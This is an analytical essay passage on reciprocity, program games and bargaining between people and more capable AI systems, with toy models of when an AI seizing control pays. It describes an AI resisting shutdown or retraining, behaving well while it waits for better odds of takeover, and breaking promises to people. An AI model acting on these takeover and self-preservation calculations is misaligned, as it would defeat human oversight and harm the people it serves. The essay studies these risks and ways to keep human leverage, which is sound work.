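Inspection can replace instrumental reciprocity, because it gives the other party a reason to cooperate without any record of past conduct, but it doesn't replace intrinsic reciprocity. PrudentBot proves that an unconditional cooperator will cooperate with it and then defects, because it loses nothing by defecting. Danielson's "reciprocal cooperator", despite its name, also defects against unconditional cooperators, while his version of the constrained maximiser cooperates with them.

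### What can go wrong

Even if Column reads Row's program carefully, Row may run a different one. In the experiments, the researchers' software ran the programs the agents had submitted. Outside the experiments, someone trusted has to make sure the submitted programs are the ones that run, just as someone has to enforce the mediators and contracts that Tewolde and colleagues tested. Testing the other program doesn't solve this problem if the program can detect a test. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always change what their programs do without changing what the other observes, then, setting aside randomised choices, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game, such as mutual defection in a prisoner's dilemma played once.

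The more transparent side can also lose out. If Column can read Row's program but Row can't read hers, his move can't depend on what she will do. She then does best by defecting, so he should defect too, and both get 1. In a repeated game, a reader can find a weakness without experimenting. If Column sees that Row plays tit-for-two-tats, she knows she can defect every other round without provoking him. But being readable can help a player who is making a demand. If Row's visible program is an extortioner and he can't change it, Column does best by cooperating in every round, even though most of the gain goes to Row.

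If both players see this advantage, they may make incompatible demands. Suppose any agreement gives one player 4 and the other 2, and each gets 1 if they fail to agree. A program that accepts only 4 gets it against a program that will accept 2. If both players submit the demanding program, each gets 1, and reading the other's code doesn't help because both programs have already been submitted. Each player therefore has a reason to commit before the other's program is available to read.

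Some commitments can't be carried out together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a player committed to making the same move as the other and an opponent committed to making the opposite one. No pair of moves satisfies both, and programs written this way might run forever. Well-meant rules can also conflict. Under one of Glass's strategies, a player refuses to share with anyone who shares unconditionally, on the grounds that such people subsidise cheats. Under another, a player refuses to share with anyone who would take from an unconditional sharer. Glass argues that either rule can help keep cooperation stable, but a player following one will take from a player following the other, and vice versa.

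Program games have many equilibria, as repeated games do under the folk theorem. Lin and colleagues note that programs can sustain in a single round any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what he could secure alone, including very unequal ones. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. Even a fair rule may not settle the outcome. If two players each share only with those who would share with them, both sharing and both refusing are consistent with the rule. In Glass's tournament the model decided that this strategy would share with its own copy, though the rule doesn't require it. Proof-searching programs avoid this ambiguity through Löb's theorem, but their designers still have to choose programs that can prove things about each other. Two designers who have never spoken might each submit a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, and both programs would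 defect if their code differed at all.

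## Reciprocity between people and more capable AI systems

Tit-for-tat, contracts and programs that read each other all work by giving each side something to lose if it cheats. A party that becomes capable enough may be able to take what it now gets through trade and leave the other side unable to respond. People might one day be that other side, like the rational creatures Hume imagined who are too weak to make anyone feel their resentment.

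### When seizing control pays

The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers measure nothing real. An AI system gets g in every period from trading with people. It could instead try to seize control, which costs c once. With probability p the attempt succeeds and yields k in every period, starting at once. Otherwise the system gets nothing from then on. Trading forever is worth g/(1 − δ), and an attempt is worth pk/(1 − δ) − c on average, so seizure pays when

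(pk − g)/(1 − δ) > c.

If g = 3, k = 5, p = 0.8 and c = 10, an attempt yields an average of 4 per period, 1 more than trade. The extra 1 per period outweighs c when δ exceeds 0.9.

| δ | Value of trading forever | Value of trying to seize control |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | −2 |
| 0.8 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.95 | 60 | 70 |
| 0.99 | 300 | 390 |

In the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, two grim-trigger players can cooperate once δ reaches 1/2, and more patience makes cooperation safer. Here patience works against cooperation, because the system bears the loss from an attempt once but keeps the gains from a victory forever, and the losers can't retaliate. Peace is safe at every level of patience only if trade yields at least as much per period as an attempt does on average, which with these numbers means p is at most 0.6.

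Economists found the same effect in conflicts between people. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000), in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information*, showed that two rational, well-informed opponents may fight even when settling would be better for both in the short run. If an advantage over an opponent today leads to an advantage later, the rewards of war compound, and a side that settles gives up its chance of a permanent advantage. McBride and Skaperdas (2005), in *Explaining Conflict in Low-Income Countries*, extended this idea to a model with no final period, in which the opponents can't enforce a long-term agreement on arms. Their later laboratory test, *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (2014), found that open conflict became more likely as the future became more important. The prospect of a lasting advantage gives these opponents a reason to fight, whereas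 Fearon's patient states only took longer to agree on terms.

The chance of success may also rise over time. If p is 0.5 today, an attempt yields 2.5 per period on average, less than trade, so even a very patient system keeps trading. But if the system expects p to reach 0.8 in ten periods, and δ is 0.95, its best plan is to trade until then and try to seize control afterwards. People could not predict the attempt from the system's good conduct during those ten periods.

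A system that would gain by seizing control now may still prefer to wait. With p at 0.8 and δ at 0.95, an attempt is worth 70. If p will be 0.81 next period, trading once more and then attempting is worth about 70.5. But waiting is no longer better if the chance that people will switch the system off first is above about 0.7%. An off switch can therefore lead the system to make an attempt sooner, as well as make the attempt less likely to succeed. People who expect p to rise also have a reason to act early, while they still can.

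### Rights to trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) analyse this mutual fear and propose a legal remedy. They focus on AI systems that have goals in conflict with ours, can anticipate what others will do, and are moderately powerful. Such a system has some chance of escaping human control but takes a real risk by fighting.

Under current law, an AI system is its developer's property. A company would rather have a system that shares 80% of its goals than one that shares 40%, so it has a reason to shut down or retrain the second. Shutdown or retraining would stop the system from achieving its goals, so the system has a reason to resist, and its resistance gives people a stronger reason to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein model the result as a prisoner's dilemma between humanity and AI, in which attacking is defection and the payoffs, in thousands, are the standard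 5, 3, 1 and 0.

Several obvious remedies fail. Threatening to punish a system adds little deterrence if it already expects people to shut it down. People could grant it a right not to be shut down, but they would lose about as much from this as the system would gain, so the system has reason to doubt that they would respect the right once it became inconvenient. A court could not enforce a contract in which the two sides promised not to destroy each other, because the victim of a breach would no longer exist to sue.

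Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations already can. People might promise a system computing power in exchange for a cure for one type of cancer. A court can enforce a bargain of this size, both sides gain from it, and they can make another afterwards.

To see how trade changes the game, let peace also allow trade worth 0.5 per period to each side. With δ at 0.9, this adds 5 to the payoff for mutual peace:

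| | AI system keeps the peace | AI system attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **People keep the peace** | 8, 8 | 0, 5 |
| **People attack** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

With trade, attacking is no longer always the better choice. Each side expects to do better by keeping the peace if it thinks there is at least a one-in-four chance that the other will too. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, so trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it.

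In this version, unlike in the seizure model, patience favours peace, because victory is worth a fixed 5 while the gains from trade accumulate. If victory also yields something in every period, patience makes both options more valuable, and the outcome again depends on whether trade yields more per period than an attempt does on average. Salib and Goldstein think trade would yield more, because it creates enormous wealth in the long run, whereas violence destroys wealth. Their argument is persuasive as long as people produce much of the wealth, but weaker if the winner could produce nearly as much alone.

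A 2025 extension of the game replaces humanity with particular human actors. In one version, the players are a company and the AI system it built. At first the system depends on the company's computers and staff, so attacking a peaceful company gives it a payoff of only 1.5, compared with 4 from mutual peace. Each player then does best by staying peaceful if the other does. Later the system can maintain itself, and attacking a peaceful company gives it 5. It now does better by attacking whatever the company does, and the company, foreseeing this, attacks too.

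Another version concerns a government that has built the AI system into its defences and power grid. Mutual peace gives each side 3.5. Attacking a peaceful opponent gives the government 1.5 and the system 1.8, because each would damage something it relies on. Each side should then keep the peace if it thinks there is at least about a 23% chance that the other will. All these payoffs are guesses, but they show why dependence matters. Each version also has only one human player, which leaves out competition between people. For example, two rival companies might each offer a powerful system concessions that they would not have made without a rival, because each fears that the other will reach an agreement with it first.

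### Deals with systems that are still weak

A system that is unlikely to win should settle for little. In the seizure model, it does at least as well by keeping the peace if it gets

pk − (1 − δ)c

per period from doing so. With k at 5, c at 10 and δ at 0.95, this amount rises quickly with its chance of success:

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Least it must get per period from peace |
|---|---|
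| 20% | 0.5 |
| 50% | 2.0 |
| 80% | 3.5 |
| 100% | 4.5 |

In 2025 the AI safety researchers Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris proposed making deals that would require relatively little from people, with AI systems that have aims of their own but are too weak to be confident of taking over. Such a system might reveal its aims or work honestly on safety research, and people would compensate it later.

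Since the system does its part first, the deal depends on people keeping their word. The system may doubt that they will, because a company gains nothing more by paying once it has learned what it wanted to know. Developers also routinely test models with invented situations, so a system may mistake a real offer for a test. A company could make its offers more credible by paying in small instalments, placing money with an independent trustee, and building a record of honest dealing with earlier models.

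Other deals depend on the AI system keeping a promise. People might let a young system grow into a superintelligence, far more capable than any person, if it promises to spend a large share of its resources on a good future for humanity. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that people should refuse because they couldn't punish a superintelligence for breaking its promise, so it would keep the promise only if it valued doing so as an end in itself.

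The essay gives an evolutionary reason to doubt that a more capable AI system would honour its agreements with people. Much as Trivers did, it treats people's distaste for cheating as an instinct that evolved because honest dealing usually benefited them. Training is unlikely to give an AI system the same instinct. Human honour is also unreliable when power is very unequal. For example, Europeans broke treaties with Native American tribes once the tribes could no longer resist.

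Language models learn from text by people who share this distaste, and developers can train them to keep promises, so the comparison with evolution may understate the chance that they will. The essay accepts that weaker systems may keep deals for this reason. It predicts that this habit will not last in a superintelligence, which may feel no more bound by an earlier version's promise than most adults feel by promises they made at age four. Nobody can test this prediction on current systems.

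A second argument in the essay is stronger, because it applies even if some systems are honourable. People can't tell which systems would keep a promise after becoming superintelligent. The essay compares people in this position to a used-car dealer's customers. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the dealer wants $8,000. Buying makes sense only if the car is more than 80% likely to work. The dealer's assurances don't help, because an honest dealer and a crook would give the same ones. An AI system could offer tools for checking its intentions, but people would then have to check the tools. The system might also be sincerely wrong about what it will later choose.

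If people could tell which AI systems would keep the bargain, they would release only those, and a system that wanted its freedom would have a reason to be one of them. Two superintelligences might be able to tell whether the other would keep a bargain by inspecting each other, as programs like FairBot do, but people can't yet inspect an AI system well enough to do this.

### What reciprocity requires of the stronger party

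Yudkowsky has stated three conditions for reciprocity to be strategic rather than just an evolved habit. The reciprocating agent must follow *logical decision theory*, which means it chooses as if its decision also determines what others predict it will decide. The other party must be good enough at predicting such agents and must have negotiating power.

These conditions make sense for a single exchange in which one side performs first. Suppose a driver stranded in the desert promises to pay a stranger $1,000 in town for a ride there. Once in town, the driver gains nothing by paying. But if the stranger can accurately predict whether he will pay, only a driver who would pay gets the ride, and a driver who follows logical decision theory takes this into account. If the stranger can't predict what he will do, the driver doesn't have this reason to pay.

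Critics of this claim replied that repeated exchanges require much less. A self-interested player who cares only about the consequences of each move will cooperate with a simple tit-for-tat program if δ is high enough, even though neither the player nor the program meets the first two conditions. The reply is correct, but the power to affect someone's later payoffs is a kind of negotiating power, so the third condition remains. A very capable AI system might escape this power by making itself independent of anything people can give or withhold.

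Salib and Goldstein argue that people may remain useful for a long time because of *comparative advantage*. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can produce 100 units of research or 50 units of maintenance, and a person can produce 1 unit of research or 2 of maintenance. The system is better at both. But if the person spends an hour on maintenance, the system saves 1/25 of an hour, in which it can produce 4 units of research. The person could have produced only 1 unit of research in that hour, so both gain if the system gives the person more than 1 unit and less than 4 in exchange.

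This shows that the system can gain from trade, but not that it would gain more from trade than from seizure. People need land and energy, which the system could also use. In the example, an hour of human work saves the system 2.4 minutes. If the resources that support a person for an hour could run the system for more than 2.4 minutes, it would gain more by taking them, unless its losses from fighting were too great. Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to moderately powerful systems and accept that a system able to overpower humanity reliably may need nothing from people.

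Courts can enforce a contract against an AI system only while the police, banks and data centres that carry out their orders can still act against it. Salib and Goldstein reply that law can matter even when nobody can force a party to obey it, because it gives millions of people a shared expectation of what others will do. This could help people resist a violation together. But it will not restrain a system that expects to defeat them even if they act together.

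Competition among AI systems could supply the missing force. If several have different aims and similar strength, one that attacks people may expect the others to stop it. They might do so because they also trade with people, or because they expect a system that breaks its word to people to cheat them next. But a system could keep its word only to those who can tell in advance whether it will, as a car dealer might be honest only with mechanics. Its rivals could then have good reason to trust it even while it broke its promises to people. Systems that can inspect each other might even agree to divide people's property among themselves. Salib and Goldstein's model leaves out such interactions among AI systems by treating them all as one player. They defend this choice by arguing that copies with the same goals could coordinate, and that the first very capable system might discourage investment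 in others.

An AI system might also return past help without expecting further gain, as intrinsic reciprocators do, but people could not infer this from its good behaviour while it still needed them.

### How people treat machines

Reciprocity also depends on how people treat AI systems, and so far they have treated them less generously than they treat each other. In nine experiments published in 2021, Jurgis Karpus and colleagues had people play social dilemmas with either a person or an AI system. The players expected an AI partner to cooperate as much as a human one, so distrust doesn't explain why they returned its cooperation less often and exploited it more. They seem to have felt less obliged to it.

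*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) examined this with a current language model, GPT-5.4. At Osaka University, 78 people each played ten rounds of a bargaining game, a third of them against each other and the rest against the model. The first player proposed a division of 100 points. If the second player rejected it, they made a counteroffer, and if the first player rejected that, the first player made a final offer. Each delay multiplied the first player's points by 0.6 and the second's by 0.4. If both players were purely self-interested, the first would take all 100 points in the last stage. Because of the delay, those points would be worth 60 to the first player in the middle stage, so the second would have to offer 60 and keep 40. Those 40 points would be worth 16 to the second player at the start, so an opening offer of 16 should be enough.

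Hardly anyone offered so little, but people offered less to the machine:

| Opponent | Average opening offer by people | Even splits, out of 130 offers | People's acceptance of opening offers below 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 41.7 | 27 | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.2 | 9 | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4, whose points could go to a participant | 38.3 | 11 | 97.6% |

People were thus less generous to the machine but about as ready to reject its unequal offers. GPT-5.4's first offer was nearly always 40 of the 100 points. Some players rejected it even though they could not earn more by doing so, since all 100 points would be worth only 40 after the delay. Returning good for good and returning harm for harm again seem to be separate motives.

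In the last condition, there was a 50% chance that a participant's pay would depend on what an AI player had earned against someone else. Fu and colleagues interpret the higher acceptance rate as concern for the person who might benefit. But to avoid hinting at what the researchers expected, the instructions told participants only that their own pay might depend on the AI's earnings. Some may have accepted because they thought they might receive the AI's points themselves. With 26 people in each condition, the experiment can't separate these explanations.

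Similar behaviour appears in larger groups and in competition. In *People escalate against a competitor labelled human and hold back against one labelled an optimising machine* (2026), 1,033 pairs competed for prizes over 30 rounds. Two people sometimes reached an unspoken truce, taking turns winning cheaply. Both players came out ahead in 14.9% of human pairs, but in only 5.1% of pairs that included a machine. The machines had not been designed to cooperate, so people may have had little to reciprocate.

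### What follows from exploiting compliant machines

If machines accept bad terms, people have no reason to offer better ones. This may be harmless while a machine has no interests and nobody else depends on what it earns. It matters more if people go on offering bad terms to systems that can respond. In the seizure model, an AI system that receives 3 per period from trade benefits from attempting a seizure only if δ exceeds 0.9. If people give it only 2.5 because they are used to machines that accept anything, the threshold drops to 0.85. A system that learns how people treated its compliant predecessors also has less reason to believe people's promises.

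Machines could be designed to refuse unfair offers. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) simulated people who play the ultimatum game and copy whoever does well. Proposers offered either 10% or 50% of the sum, and receivers either accepted anything or insisted on half. Some AI agents always made fair offers, and others always refused unfair ones.

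Refusing low offers worked much better than making generous ones. A proposer who offers 10% keeps 90% if the receiver accepts, while one who offers half always keeps 50%, so low offers do worse once more than four in nine receivers refuse them. Generous AI proposers give receivers no similar reason to become stricter, because receivers who would accept anything get the same offers. When the simulated people almost always copied higher earners, 58 strict AI receivers among 100 human ones were enough to make both human proposers and human receivers fair, while generous AI proposers had no effect on either group. An AI proposer that could predict receivers' standards and offered half only to those who insisted on it worked even better.

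In the model, people copy their standards from high earners, whereas many real people already refuse unfair offers. The model's refusing machines also enforce a fair standard, but a capable system that had learned to punish people for low offers could enforce one that suited itself or its owner, much as an extortioner does. Designers can limit this danger by letting a system decline a bad deal but giving it no way to retaliate.

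### Delegates of unequal quality

People may face more capable AI systems as other people's negotiators long before any AI system could seize control. If Mira can afford a better negotiating agent than Jonas, their bargain may favour her even though they are otherwise equal. Her agent might work out the rule that his follows and exploit it, as a player can with tit-for-two-tats. In a real market, Jonas might not notice. If her agent gains an extra 2% on each of a hundred purchases, no single purchase looks like a defection, so he has nothing to retaliate against.

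Using an agent may also lead others to treat a person less favorably. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, had 2,234 people play ten rounds in groups of three. In each round, any two or more players could agree on how to divide 12 points, leaving out anyone who didn't join. All the players were people, but the screen described some of them to the others as AI. In mixed groups, players labeled as AI earned an average of £0.725 per round, about 18% less than the £0.879 earned by players labeled as human.

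The gap was nearly the same when the instructions described the AI as acting for a person (£0.148) as when they described it as acting independently (£0.160). If this holds in real negotiations, an agent would have to earn about 21% more than its owner could under equal treatment to make up for being labeled an AI. This would be a bigger problem for people with mediocre agents than for people with excellent ones. Godazgar and colleagues did not vary the quality of the players' decisions, so they could not measure how decision quality and the label combine to affect earnings.

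Guaranteeing everyone a place in agreements would not be enough, because about 71% of the earnings gap between the AI-labelled players and the others came from worse terms within agreements. The AI-labelled players joined 83.5% of final agreements, and the others joined 88.2%. Regulators could check whether people with cheaper agents systematically pay more for the same goods. Standard contracts would also help, because they leave less for an able negotiator to gain. A public or cooperative negotiating service could give poorer people agents comparable to those of the firms they deal with, though it would need protection from firms that studied its rules.

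### Keeping human leverage

Against a patient AI system, lasting changes to what it can gain protect people better than imposing a large one-off loss. In the original example, with δ at 0.95, raising the loss from an attempt from 10 to more than 20 is enough to deter the system. With δ at 0.99, the loss would have to exceed 100. Cutting the system's chance of success below 60% or raising its gain from trade above 4 deters it however patient it is.

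People could make an AI system less likely to succeed in seizing control by keeping power stations, chip factories and repair work under separate human control. This would also make seizing control less valuable, since the system could not run the economy it took over. People could grant computing power for a limited time, so that a system depends on renewals, and avoid transfers they can't reverse. Independent AI systems could watch for preparations to seize control, if people could stop them from colluding.

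Property rights raise what an AI system gains from peace, but a system that can save and invest may also buy the means to do without people. If this raises its chance of success in breaking the peace from 60% to 80%, it must receive 1 more per period to have the same incentive to keep the peace.

People also have to keep their leverage over AI systems while competing with one another. A company that replaces the last people who know how to run its power grid saves money immediately, but everyone shares the loss of leverage. Companies therefore face a prisoner's dilemma among themselves.
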